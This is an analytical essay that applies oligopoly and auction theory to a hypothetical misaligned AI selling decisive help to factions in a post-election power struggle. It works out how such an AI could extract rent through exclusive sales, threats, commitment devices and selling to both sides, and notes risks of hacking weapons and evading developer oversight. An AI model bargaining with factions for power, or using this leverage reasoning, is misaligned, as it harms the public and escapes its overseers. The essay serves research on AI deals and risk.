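# Price competition among interchangeable AI suppliers: would rival AI systems bid away what a single AI ally could demand?

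## What is an AI kingmaker, and what counts as its rent?

In politics, a kingmaker is a party that cannot win power for itself but whose support decides which of two rivals wins it. A small party that holds the balance in a hung parliament, for example, can demand ministries that its votes alone would never earn. An AI kingmaker would be an advanced AI system that has aims of its own and can ask for something in return for helping one of two human factions against the other, where its help decides which one wins. A faction here is any human side in a contest for power, whether a state, a party, an army or a company. The AI can ask for a great deal if no other AI can tip the contest, but if several can give the same help, they have to compete, and the economics of markets with few sellers offers a way to work out how far that competition would reduce what each of them gets.

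### The case

Suppose that after a disputed election, a country's government holds the capital and about half of the army, and a coalition of the opposition and several generals holds the rest. Neither side can beat the other. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, could break the stalemate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study of how small groups might use AI to seize power, suggests that AI could help with political strategy, propaganda and finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards, and that systems with strong hacking abilities could capture autonomous weapons the military has already deployed. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A modest addition to one side might therefore decide the outcome. Forethought worries about a group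 with exclusive access to such systems, but in the kingmaker case neither faction has exclusive access, and the AI bargains with both.

An AI that bargains in this way is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers and users did not intend and would not endorse. Saying that an AI has aims need not imply that it has an inner life. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats an AI's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does, and cites experiments in which researchers have already observed AI systems acting as if they had goals, including some their developers did not intend. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues similarly in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that a deal requires only that the AI acts as though it can make one. Below, "want" describes only how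 an AI acts.

The kingmaker case applies to an AI that is capable enough to decide a contest between human factions but not capable enough to take power for itself. This middle range can exist because deciding a contest between nearly equal sides can take far less power than ruling, and an AI without soldiers or legal standing may need a human ally to turn its abilities into power. Still, an AI strong enough to win a civil war for a faction might be able to win it for itself, especially since a faction that lets an AI run its networks and plan its campaign gives up much of its ability to keep that AI in check. Nobody knows how wide the middle range is or how long AI systems would stay in it.

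### Price, surplus and rent

The price is whatever a faction gives the AI for its help, whether money, computing power, freedom of action, legal protection or promised influence. It falls between the AI's reservation price, which is the least the AI would accept, and the faction's willingness to pay, which is the most the faction would give. That maximum equals how much the help improves the faction's prospects.

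*Used Car Salesbots?*, a paper on language models as bargaining agents, illustrates the limits with a bag of rice. The buyer could get one elsewhere for $2, and the seller could sell it elsewhere for $1. Any price between $1 and $2 leaves both better off than walking away, so they are haggling over the $1 difference, which economists call the surplus.

No market shows the two limits in a struggle for power, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the government values victory at 200 units, and the AI's help would raise its chance of winning from one half to near certainty. If the AI would otherwise stay out of the contest, the government should be willing to pay about 100. (If the AI would otherwise join the other side, its help makes a bigger difference and the government should be willing to pay more, which is why a lone AI can charge so much.) Suppose also that the AI's reservation price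 is 10. The surplus is then 90. If the two agree on a price of 60, the government gets 40 of the surplus and the AI gets 50. That 50 is the AI's rent, the part of the price above its reservation price. The other 10 only makes up for what the AI gave up or risked by helping.

To predict where a price will settle, economists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own. Driving on the right is an equilibrium in a country where everyone else does it. In a market for AI help at equilibrium, no AI could do better by asking for more or less while the others' offers stayed the same, and no faction could do better by taking a different offer. An equilibrium need not be fair, or good for anyone outside the deal.

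### What could a faction pay with?

Most proposals start with money or computing power. Money is useful to an AI only if somebody will spend it on the AI's behalf. *Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 Redwood Research essay by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, proposes that the developer give money to a foundation, earmarked for a particular AI's interests, and that trustees decide with that AI how to use it. They might buy computing time for the AI to reflect on its values, donate to a cause it favours, or invest the money for later.

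A faction could offer things that no foundation can. It can promise that, if it wins control of the state, it will protect the AI from being switched off, give it a legal right to own property, or give it a say in how the country runs its data centres. These rewards differ a good deal in how much lasting power they give the AI. An AI whose aims are modest or short-lived might settle for a block of computing time for a favourite task, which the faction could easily spare. An AI with open-ended aims would have more use for influence, which a faction has most reason to fear giving.

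There is little evidence yet that payment changes how AI systems behave. Transformer reports an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, Claude's developer. They gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, in some versions with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice, and tested whether this stopped it from lying to them. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time when offered one, and they did donate the $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, so the model apparently responded to the offer but not to the cash. This is weak evidence about an AI that would bargain over the fate of a government, but it is also a reason for caution about the figures above, which assume that an AI can rank every form of payment on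 a single scale.

### What sets the reservation price?

Bargaining guarantees each party only what it would get if the talks failed, and Mohseni builds a model of human-AI relations on this point. The AI's reservation price therefore starts from its best alternative to a deal.

For the AIs that Redwood Research has in mind, that alternative is poor. An "early schemer" is a misaligned AI that works covertly against its developers but has no more than about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future. It should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete. It can hope that a successor happens to share its goals, or that one which seizes power will reward it for having helped, but the two can't agree terms in advance. It can also secretly try to shape the successor's goals through training, but its own developers failed to do this with it, and they didn't have to hide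 their work. An AI with such prospects should accept a small offer, but one with a good chance of taking power itself would not, and Redwood Research expects that many such AIs would ignore the offer and try to take power.

In the disputed election, the AI's alternative to helping a faction is to go on working for its developer. Helping also puts the AI at risk. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out in Transformer that an AI which reveals its misalignment gives its developers reason to modify it or keep it out of use. An AI that approaches a faction runs the same risk, because the faction may report it. The reservation price counts only what the AI could get without a deal with either side, so it excludes the other faction's bid, which affects how high the price can go.

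Doubt about payment raises the reservation price. Suppose the AI would help in return for a guaranteed payment worth 10. If it thinks the faction will pay with probability *q*, it needs a promise of at least 10/*q*, which is 20 when *q* is one half and 100 when *q* is one tenth. A promise of 100 would use up the whole surplus in the example, leaving no deal to make. This calculation assumes that the AI cares only about the average outcome; a cautious AI would ask for more. An AI has good reasons for doubt. No law stops anyone from defrauding it, as Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* observes, and its developers have, one way or another, selected all the information it has ever seen. Researchers also place models in invented situations to see how they behave, so a generous offer may well look like another test. Raising the offer helps only up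 to a point, because an implausibly high offer can damage credibility, as Redwood Research notes.

A faction's promises are harder to believe than a developer's. If a faction promises influence, it can deliver only after it wins, when it no longer needs the help, and it cannot deliver at all if it loses. Redwood Research calls this a "commitment problem", a term it borrows from the political scientist James Fearon, who used it to explain why rational states go to war when both would prefer a settlement. Neither state can bind itself to keep the terms later.

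The AI may also fear seizure. Even if a faction pays in full, the AI may lose what it received, because an AI cannot hold property or enforce a contract. Corporations can do both without being conscious, and Salib would extend these rights to AI systems. Until some legislature does so, a bank, a court or the next government can empty an account in an AI's name. If the AI expects a 50% chance of being paid and a 50% chance of keeping the payment, the promise it needs rises from 10 to 40.

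The AI earns no rent from the promised 40, because one chance in four of enjoying it is worth 10 to the AI, which is what it would have taken from a trusted partner. A faction that keeps its word still hands over four times that amount, so an outsider might wrongly conclude that the AI had driven a hard bargain. Mistrust raises the price of the AI's help without adding to its rent. The faction could avoid both discounts by paying in advance, say in computing time that the AI uses at once, but it would then risk the AI taking the payment and doing nothing.

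### Buying safety and buying victory

Most writing on deals with misaligned AIs is about a different purchase from a faction buying an AI's help. *Dealmaking (AI)*, a short reference entry, defines the agenda as offering AIs compensation for acting safely and usefully. In Redwood Research's central example, a developer pays an AI to demonstrate how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, disclose the security holes it knows about, and not attempt a takeover. The reasoning about reservation prices applies fairly well to factions, but the rest of this work needs to be applied more carefully.

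A developer runs the AI it bargains with, and its ability to monitor, retrain or shut down the AI weakens the AI's bargaining position. A faction may have only a customer's access. The two kinds of deal also affect other people differently. The developer and the early schemer both stand to gain from stopping some later, more dangerous AI, so a deal between them can leave most people better off. A faction competes against other people, who lose whatever it gains by winning. The surplus in the example goes only to the two parties to the deal, so a bargain that suits both of them could be a disaster for the country.

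Rivalry also changes what the buyer will pay. A developer buying evidence of misalignment weighs the price against other ways of reducing risk, while a faction must consider what happens if its enemy buys the help instead. But the faction may have other AIs to turn to. Redwood Research touches on this competition in its work on deals, saying that the most humans should pay an AI depends mainly on how much value it can provide and whether they could make a deal with another AI instead.

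### Rent is not influence

A lower price would benefit the faction that pays it, but it would not mean that AI systems had become less powerful. If competition pushed the price in the example from 60 down to 10, the AI's rent would fall from 50 to nothing, but the AI would still be planning the campaign and running the networks. Its influence over events might even grow, because both factions would use more AI at the lower price. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes this kind of growth outside war, as companies adopt AI under competitive pressure and states come to see it as a strategic necessity. The resulting misalignment of institutions with human interests does not require AI systems to deliberately seek power.

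Influence is easy to confuse with payment because it can also serve as payment. When a faction promises an AI a permanent say in government, that promise is part of the AI's price, and competition among AIs can reduce how much the faction has to promise. Influence that an AI gains merely because a faction comes to depend on it is not part of the price, since the faction has promised nothing. The price also excludes what an AI takes without asking, such as computing capacity it diverts to a task of its own. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models that case.

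### What the answer depends on

There appears to be no published model in which rival factions bid for the help of one or several misaligned AIs. The nearest work includes a result of Mohseni's on AIs that compete to be the partner of humanity as a single party, and two papers, *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) and *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), on differently misaligned AI providers whose users are not fighting one another. Any answer for the kingmaker has to borrow from the general theory of markets with few sellers. In the simplest version of that theory, sellers of the same thing bid the price down until no rent remains. Applied to AI help, the result rests on five conditions, none of them obviously true and each able to fail without the others:

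1. Each AI can supply as much help as the factions want.
2. The AIs are so alike that a faction does not care which one it gets.
3. A faction can change its supplier at no cost.
4. Each AI will undercut the others when it gains by doing so.
5. A faction can check the quality of the help it gets, so that the AI gains nothing beyond the agreed price.

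## How much could a single AI charge two evenly matched factions?

Competition among AIs can only reduce what a single AI would have earned, so this section works out the single AI's price first. It returns to the disputed election with new invented figures, which all the later cases also use. Victory is worth 100 to each faction. Without AI help, each wins with probability 0.5. If the AI helps only one side, that side wins with probability 0.9. If it helps both, each again wins with probability 0.5. The AI's reservation price is 5 for each faction it serves.

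### From the odds to the price

A faction that cares only about its average outcome values an even chance of victory at 50, a 0.9 chance at 90 and a 0.1 chance at 10. How much it will pay for help depends on what it thinks will happen if it refuses.

Suppose the government believes that if it refuses to buy the AI's help, nobody gets it. Buying then moves the government from 50 to 90, so it will pay up to 40. If it instead believes that the AI would then help the opposition, refusing leaves it with 10 and buying still gives it 90, so it will pay up to 80. It will pay twice as much for the same help because refusing would leave it much worse off.

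The AI could also serve both sides. Once the opposition has help, the government stands at 10 without help and at 50 with it, so it will pay up to 40, and so will the opposition. The AI again collects 80 but must cover its reservation price twice, so its rent is 70, compared with 75 if it sells to only one side.

Each faction ends up with 10 whether the government buys the AI's help alone or both factions buy it, compared with 50 if the AI had never existed. If the government buys alone, it pays 80 and has a 0.9 chance of victory, worth 90, while the opposition pays nothing and has a chance worth 10. If both buy, each pays 40 and has an even chance, worth 50. The AI's help adds nothing to what the factions have between them, because any probability one side gains the other loses, so the whole 80 comes out of what they already had.

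These prices are ceilings. At exactly 80 the government gains nothing by buying, so the AI would have to leave it slightly more than 10. But leaders who expect to be executed if they lose may pay more than an average outcome would justify.

### The harm to the side that does not buy

Selling AI help to one faction harms the other, whereas selling someone a bag of rice leaves the neighbours no worse off. Economists call such harm to an outsider a negative externality. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, worked out how much a seller can collect when a sale has this effect.

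Jehiel and colleagues open with the case of Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil after the Soviet Union broke up. By one estimate, a working arsenal would have cost it more than $5 billion a year. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles, but both feared that other countries would get hold of weapons or nuclear material. Ukraine agreed to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state and began dismantling the missiles. In 1994 it got $350 million in American economic aid, another $350 million towards the dismantling and a further $200 million, while Russia was believed to have cancelled about $900 million of debt. Neither country received any missiles in return. Ukraine had other reasons to disarm, and Jehiel and colleagues claim only that their model adds an economic element to the explanation.

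In the model, one seller has a single item that it cannot divide. Each buyer has a valuation, meaning what it would gain by owning the item, and suffers some harm if another buyer gets it. Buyers can stay away from the sale, but they can't escape its consequences. The seller therefore announces in advance that if a buyer refuses to take part, the item will go to whichever rival that buyer fears most. Under that threat, a buyer will pay to avoid its worst outcome even if it gets nothing else. With two identical buyers, where *v* is the valuation and *h* the harm, the most the seller can collect comes to

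*R* = 2*h* + max(0, *v* − *h*).

In the example, help on one side raises that side's prospects from 50 to 90 and cuts the other's from 50 to 10, so *v* and *h* are both 40 and *R* is 80. *v* and *h* are always equal when one side must win and both value victory equally. A lone AI facing two such factions can therefore collect twice what its help would be worth to either faction if the other could not get it.

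When the harm is larger than the valuation, the seller does best to keep the item and charge everyone for not selling it. Here the harm equals the valuation, so the AI collects 80 whether it sells to one side or to neither. Helping neither side also saves it the cost of helping, so its rent would be highest, at 80, if it stayed out of the contest and charged each faction 40 for doing so.

| Whom the AI helps | Government pays | Opposition pays | Each faction ends with | AI's rent |
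|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI exists | 0 | 0 | 50 | – |
| Government only | 80 | 0 | 10 | 75 |
| Both | 40 | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Neither, and both pay | 40 | 40 | 10 | 80 |

A real AI would not know exactly what victory is worth to each side. Jehiel and colleagues also analyze a case with two buyers, where each buyer's valuation and the harm it would do the other lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only that buyer knows them. The seller's best procedure is to sell only if one of the valuations is above 3/4, and to charge every buyer at least 3/8, including those with no chance of getting the item. It collects about 1.11 on average. Averaging the formula for a fully informed seller over the same range gives about 1.28, so this seller loses around 13% of its revenue by not knowing the buyers' values. An AI's uncertainty about what victory is worth to the factions would therefore probably not, alone,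 save them much.

### Does the AI have to be believed?

The government pays 80 only because it expects the AI to go to the opposition otherwise. The AI doesn't have to threaten or bluff, because it would gain by selling to the opposition. If the government turns the AI down for good, the opposition will pay up to 40 for help, and the AI will earn a rent of up to 35 by giving it.

In *Strategic Nonparticipation*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996) studied sealed-bid auctions for a single item when each bidder suffers if another one wins. With two bidders, the winner pays at least the loser's valuation plus the harm the loser suffers, which in the example is 40 plus 40. The seller gets this price by opening the bids, without making any threats. Haggling skill hardly matters either, because if the government talked the AI down to 50, the opposition would offer 51 rather than lose the AI and be left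 with 10. Jehiel and Moldovanu suggest that the same logic applies to star baseball players, whose price reflects the damage they could do on a rival team.

All this assumes that the AI doesn't mind who wins. If an opposition victory would be bad for its own aims, it would want more than 5 to help the opposition, and it might refuse even 40. The government would then have no reason to pay more than 40. If it knew the AI's preference, it might pay much less, because an AI that wants the government to win has a reason to help for nothing.

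Some threats work only if the target believes them. For example, the AI could threaten to help the opposition for free unless the government pays. Carrying out this threat would cost the AI 5 and earn it nothing, so it would have no reason to do so once the government had refused. But advanced AIs may be able to bind themselves in ways that people can't. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs, Alice and Bob, in a dispute over a resource. Before they bargain, each can commit to limits on how it will bargain, open or close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments, or spend the time thinking and building better ways to commit. Each eventually settles on a "program", a procedure that can respond to the other's. Alice's program might be to demand everything if she can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise to accept no less than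 half and fight if they disagree. Once each knows the other's program, they state their demands and what they will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If not, each does what it said it would.

In the election, the AI might bind itself to help the opposition for nothing unless the government pays 80. The government could also commit itself, for example by handing the negotiation to an agent that cannot pay more than 20 and refusing to hear from the AI until it has done so. If both commit before learning what the other has done, there is no deal. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, raises the same danger for AIs in general: the ability to commit can help them cooperate, but it can also let them lock in incompatible demands. DiGiovanni therefore does not assume that bargainers reach an equilibrium. The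 rents of 75 and 70 depend on that assumption, so they are poor predictions for a contest of this kind.

Still, the government would be unwise to cap its offer while the opposition remained free to bid. In an auction, the opposition could then win the AI for little more than 20 and keep almost 70, while the government kept 10. DiGiovanni's model leaves out this kind of pressure because it includes only two parties. It also assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information.

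### Can it promise to help only one side?

The exclusive price of 80 depends on the AI selling its help only once, as an auctioneer sells a single item, but an AI that has helped the government can still help the opposition. After an exclusive sale, the opposition stands at 10 and would pay up to 40 to get back to 50. If the AI accepted, it would earn another 35 in rent, and the government would have paid 80 for an even chance worth 50, leaving it at −30. Unless the government trusts the AI to turn the opposition away, it will pay no more than 40, because it expects both sides to end up with help.

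Secrecy would make it harder for an AI to commit to limiting its sales. Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) compares a seller who commits to public offers with one who makes each buyer a private offer. In private, the seller can't commit to compensate a buyer for the harm its other sales do, and is tempted to make sales it would have ruled out in public. Much of what an AI could do for one faction, such as planning or hacking, would leave few traces the other faction could recognise.

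Losing exclusivity can reduce the AI's rent by more than the drop from 75 to 70. If the AI can serve only one side, the factions bid against each other and push the price up to 80, which gives it a rent of 75. If it will serve both, neither can shut the other out by paying more, so each bargains with the AI separately over a surplus of 35. The AI gets 70 only if it can make take-it-or-leave-it offers. If it splits the surplus evenly with each faction, each pays 22.5 and its total rent is 35.

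The government could try to give the AI a reason to stay exclusive by holding back part of the 80 until the contest is over. The AI gains 35 by cheating, so if the government is certain to detect cheating, holding back slightly more than 35 is enough. If the chance of detection is only even, the government must hold back more than 70. Redwood Research proposes something similar for developers, who would keep most of an AI's payment in escrow until the world was stable enough for people to judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. A faction could look for a trustee abroad, since the factions are fighting partly for control of the courts at home.

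Technical enforcement might one day work better. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents negotiate their own contracts in a game that combines bargaining with moving towards a goal. They found that such contracts can improve cooperation more than ordinary trading does. But better enforcement would not necessarily help the factions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which sets out commitments that AI agents cannot break, acknowledges that credible commitments can also make threats more credible. An AI that could prove it would serve only one side could hold the auction and charge 80.

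The scheme in which both factions pay the AI to help neither is even harder to carry out. Each faction would pay 40 for the AI to stay out, but would then have reason to offer it more to come back in secretly. Ukraine could solve this problem because a dismantled missile was no longer for sale. An AI can't dismantle its abilities and still benefit from the payment. Its developer could withdraw it from both sides, but then the developer could collect the payment instead of the AI.

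### A truce between the factions

The two factions together lose 80 by dealing with the AI. If both refused, each would keep its even chance, worth 50. But if only the opposition refuses, the government can buy help for as little as 5 and finish with 85. Jehiel and colleagues found the same temptation in their model, where all the buyers gain if they stay away together, but each gains more by going back while the others stay away.

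Side payments between the factions don't remove the problem. Jehiel and Moldovanu proved that when the parties can make any agreement they like, some group can always do better by breaking whatever agreement they reach, unless one buyer's valuation is at least twice the harm its purchase does to the others. In the example, the valuation would have to be 80 instead of 40. Under the truce, each faction has 50. If the AI sells the government exclusive help for 20, the government has 70 and the opposition has 10. The opposition then offers the AI 25 to stay out, which leaves the AI better off and the opposition with 25. Both factions would now do better to drop the AI and share the 100, say 55 for the government and 45 for the opposition, and the cycle starts again.

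A truce therefore needs something outside the bargain to sustain it. An outside power could enforce it with any penalty above 35 if it were sure to detect a breach, or above 70 if it had an even chance of detecting one. A quick response by the opposition could also deter the government from breaking the truce. If the opposition sees the breach and can hire the AI before the contest is decided, the odds return to even and the government has spent its money for nothing. An AI that can't promise exclusivity therefore loses business, because neither faction has much reason to buy a lead if the AI will promptly sell the other side the same help.

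The AI can get round this by giving its help to the opposition for free. The opposition loses nothing by accepting, and the government, now at 10, will pay up to 40 to restore the balance. After covering its costs on both sides, the AI is left with a rent of 30. Quick retaliation therefore cuts the AI's rent by more than half, but only a truce that also forbids free help would eliminate it.

The factions could go further and settle the contest itself by sharing power. But Fearon argues that states can end up fighting even when both would prefer a settlement, because a promise to keep the terms is hard to believe when the balance of power is about to shift. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this argument to a war between AI and humanity, and it also applies to two human factions with an AI for hire. If the government can raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9 next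 month by hiring the AI, the opposition has little reason to believe that it will respect an equal division agreed today. The best time for a settlement may be before anyone knows whom the AI will help. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit both parties only while they share the same uncertainty about the future, and two evenly matched factions share that uncertainty until one of them hires the AI.

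### Paying out of a victory not yet won

So far the factions have paid as if they already had 80, but most of what they are fighting for goes to whoever wins. Suppose each can pay only after victory. The government could promise about 89 for exclusive help. It would owe this with probability 0.9, so the promise is worth 80 on average if the AI fully trusts the government to pay. If the AI serves both sides, each can promise 80. One of them must win, so the AI is certain to be owed 80. An AI that dislikes risk might prefer this to backing a single side, even though its rent is 5 lower.

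The AI still has to collect its payment from the winner. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that a victorious faction will pay, its expected rent falls from 75 to 35 for an exclusive sale and from 70 to 30 for a sale to both. At a 10% chance, an exclusive sale would earn it an expected 3, and selling to both would leave it worse off than helping neither. The factions can't make up for this with much larger promises, because victory is worth only 100 to them. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* considers deals in which humans would pay an AI after verifying that it had done what it agreed to. Under such a deal, a victorious government would judge whether it owed the AI payment, and it could save up to 89 by deciding that it didn't.

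Payment in advance avoids the problem, but cash is scarce. If each faction could spare only 15 before the fighting ended, the AI would earn a rent of 10 by selling to one exclusively and 20 by selling to both. An AI that doubts it will receive its share of the victory therefore has good reason to arm both factions for whatever they can pay now.

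## What happens to the price when a second, identical AI offers the same help?

Suppose a second AI becomes available in the disputed election. It can do whatever the first can, needs the same 5 for each faction it helps, and is also indifferent to who wins. Without a rival, the first AI could charge each faction 40. With one, an argument first made about sellers of mineral water implies that it can charge only 5.

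### Two springs

In 1838 the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot imagined two men who own similar springs and sell identical mineral water to the same buyers. He concluded that the price would settle below what a single owner would charge, but above what it would be with a great many sellers. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand objected in an 1883 book review that, whatever price the two owners shared, one of them could lower his alone, attract practically all the buyers and double his revenue if his rival let him. Bertrand argued that the rival would then go lower still, and the price would keep falling without limit.

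The result that two sellers are enough to bring the price down to cost came from the economist Irving Fisher in 1898. If each seller expects the other's price to stay where it is, Fisher wrote, "each would undersell the other as long as any profit remained". But he didn't think that real sellers reason like this, any more than a chess player assumes that his opponent will sit still while he takes a knight. Textbooks credit the result to Bertrand, but Magnan de Bornier (1992), in *The “Cournot-Bertrand Debate”*, argues that Bertrand never claimed it. Bertrand thought that Cournot's assumptions led to no solution, and that the sellers would therefore combine.

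In the modern model, which economists call Bertrand competition, each seller names its price once, without seeing the other's. This avoids Fisher's objection, because neither seller can react and so neither has to foresee a reaction. Two AIs that make sealed offers on the eve of a battle would be in roughly this position. If they instead bid against each other every week for a year, each could react to the other's offers, and they might come to do what Bertrand expected of the spring owners.

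### From 40 down to 5

Suppose the two systems, A and B, both ask 40, and A serves the government while B serves the opposition. Each earns a rent of 35. If A now asks 39, both factions choose A, which earns 34 from each, or 68 in all, while B earns nothing. B can win both factions back by asking 38, which brings it 66, and A can reply with 37.

| Price both AIs ask | Rent of each if they share the factions | Rent of one that asks 1 less and serves both |
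|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 | 68 |
| 20 | 15 | 28 |
| 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | −2 |

At a price of 7, a cut of a whole unit no longer pays, but a cut of half a unit does, because serving both factions at 6.5 brings in 3. In general, if both ask a price *p* and the reservation price is *c*, a cut of size *e* pays whenever

2(*p* − *c* − *e*) > *p* − *c*, which means *e* < (*p* − *c*)/2.

For every price above 5, some cut is small enough to satisfy this condition, so no price above 5 can last unless the parties can bargain only in coarse units.

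Unequal prices can't last either. If A asks 10 and B asks 20, B sells nothing and would do better at 9. If A asks 5 and B asks 10, A could raise its price to 9 and keep both customers. The only equilibrium is for both to ask 5. Neither can then gain by changing its price, because a higher price would win no customers and a lower one would lose money on each customer.

At any price below 40, each faction does better by buying help, whatever the other does. Both therefore buy at 5. Each then has an even chance of victory, worth 50, and ends with 45. When a single AI could set terms for both, each ended with 10. That AI's rent of 70 now goes to the factions, 35 to each, and the two AIs earn nothing above their reservation prices. The factions would still be better off with no AI, since each pays 5 for help that only cancels out the other's.

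A third AI would leave the price at 5, because the second has already brought it as low as it can go. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because two sellers in a real market usually both make a profit, whereas in the model they make none. The usual explanation is that real markets break one or more of the model's assumptions.

### Which assumptions hold for software?

Written out for the election, the argument needs seven premises:

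1. Either AI can give both factions all the help they want, and helping the second costs no more than helping the first.
2. The factions see no difference between the two AIs' help.
3. The two AIs have the same reservation price.
4. Each faction sees both offers and can take the cheaper one at no extra cost.
5. Each AI sets its price independently and cuts it whenever that would raise its own rent.
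6. The AI gains nothing from the deal except the price.
7. Neither faction pays the AIs to turn the other away.

Software satisfies the first premise better than most things people sell in wartime, because a developer can run a copy of a model for each faction, while a mercenary army can't fight on both sides of the same battle. If A could help only one side and made a deal with the government, B would be the opposition's only possible supplier and could charge it up to 40. Because A can help both sides, B has to keep its price down even after A has made a deal. A shortage of chips would weaken the premise, since each copy needs chips to run on.

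Two copies of one model would also satisfy premises 2 and 3 almost exactly. But copies that share the same aims have less reason to compete, so the similarity that makes their help interchangeable also casts doubt on premise 5. Models from rival developers would more plausibly compete, but their help would be less interchangeable.

If the reservation prices differ, the price falls only to about the second-lowest one, and the cheaper AI keeps the difference as rent. Suppose that A still needs 5 for each faction but B needs 15, perhaps because its developer watches it more closely, which raises its risk of discovery. A can then ask just under 15, serve both factions and earn almost 20 in rent.

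The fact that an AI is software gives little support to premises 4 and 6. A faction that has built its campaign around A may find B expensive to bring in, even if B's price is lower. And an AI that also gains something else from the work, such as access to a faction's networks, might benefit even if it charges less than 5.

### Why the price stops at 5

Competition removes the AI's rent, which is the part of the price above its reservation price of 5. No AI would accept less than 5, however many others were bidding, unless it gained in some other way.

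Competition also does not remove the extra that an AI demands when it doubts that it will be paid. If the AIs think they have only a one-in-four chance of being paid, a faction that keeps its word pays 20 and ends with 30 instead of 45. Below one chance in eight, they would demand more than the 40 that the help is worth, and adding ten more AIs with the same doubts would not lower the price. A faction that nobody trusts may gain less from a second supplier than from a trustee who can hold the payment.

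A second AI can, however, remove an AI's reluctance to help a side it opposes. Suppose both AIs would rather see the government win, and either one alone would want 25 to help the opposition: 5 for its costs and 20 because an opposition victory would be bad for its aims. With two AIs, if A expects B to help the opposition anyway, refusing won't prevent the harm to A's aims, so A may as well accept anything above 5. B can reason the same way about A, so they might both help the opposition at 5, which neither wants. Arms dealers make the same excuse when they say somebody else would have sold the weapons.

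### Could one faction pay both AIs to refuse its rival?

The most serious objection to this result is that the government might not want cheap help if the opposition gets it too. It could pay both A and B to turn the opposition away, and so restore the advantage it would have bought from a single AI.

Keeping both AIs from helping the opposition is worth 40 to the government. The opposition would pay up to 40 for an AI's help, which would give it back its even chance. Because the opposition needs only one AI, the government must match that offer to both A and B, at a total cost of 80. An AI that refuses also saves the 5 that helping would have cost it, so 35 each could be enough, but the resulting 70 is still far more than the government gains.

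With *N* suppliers and equal stakes, exclusion costs *N* times what it is worth. Leaving aside the saving on the AIs' own costs, it pays only if

*S*₁ > *N* × *S*₂,

where *S*₁ is what the advantage is worth to the side that buys the refusals and *S*₂ is what the other side would pay to prevent it. With a single AI and equal stakes, the two are level. The saving of 5 then tips the balance in favour of exclusion, which is why a lone AI earns 75 by serving one side and 70 by serving both.

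The two sides may not have equal stakes. If the government's leaders expect to be shot after a defeat while the opposition's expect exile, victory might be worth 300 to the government and 100 to the opposition. Denying the opposition AI help would then be worth 120 to the government. It could pay A and B 35 each to refuse, which would bring their combined rent back to 70, as if there were only one AI. With four AIs, the refusals would cost at least 140, and the government would do better to let the opposition have its help. A third or fourth AI therefore makes it harder for the more desperate side to pay every AI to refuse its rival, even though it doesn't lower the price in Bertrand's model.

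The same calculation applies to cash. If the AIs accept only payment in advance and the opposition can spare at most 15, the government can match the opposition's best offer to both AIs for 30, and it gains 40 by doing so. A government that still collects the taxes may well have 30 to spend, even if the two armies are evenly matched. A faction's protection against exclusion therefore depends on what it can pay before the contest is decided, however much it values victory.

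Speed and secrecy also help the side that tries to exclude its rival. Each refusal costs 40 only if the opposition learns of the government's offers and can answer them. Suppose the government approaches both AIs first, in private. An AI that rejected its offer would later have to bargain with the opposition, and if it expected to split the surplus of 35 evenly, it would expect only 17.5. The government could then buy both refusals for a little over 35, which is less than exclusion is worth to it. With three AIs, the cost would rise to more than 52.5, and the plan would fail again.

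If the government pays only A to refuse, the price is low, because A expects to earn no rent from the opposition while B is competing for the same business. The payment doesn't improve the government's odds, since B will still help the opposition, but B is now the only supplier and can charge the opposition up to 40. In the example, the government gains nothing from that higher price, because money spent on help has no effect on the fighting. In a real war, using up the opposition's money could be well worth a small payment to A.

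### One more bidder or better bargaining?

So far both AIs' reservation prices have been common knowledge. A real faction would have to guess them, and might wonder whether to look for another AI or hire a better negotiator. In *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, Bulow and Klemperer (1996) answer a similar question for someone selling a company.

In the simplest example, a company is worth nothing to its owner, and each buyer's valuation, which only that buyer knows, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An owner with one buyer and all the bargaining power does best to demand 0.5 and refuse to negotiate. The buyer accepts half the time, so the owner makes 0.25 on average. An owner with two buyers and no bargaining power lets the price rise until one of them drops out. The price is then the lower of the two valuations, which is 1/3 on average, so the owner gains more from a second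 buyer than from the power to dictate terms to one.

Bulow and Klemperer prove that this holds for any number of bidders. An auction with one extra bidder and no minimum price earns more on average than the best possible negotiation without that bidder. The result requires that the bidders look alike to the seller, that each value the company at least as much as the seller does, and that their marginal revenue slope downwards, a standard technical condition. For the auction to beat every possible form of negotiation, the bidders must also be indifferent to risk and have independent private information.

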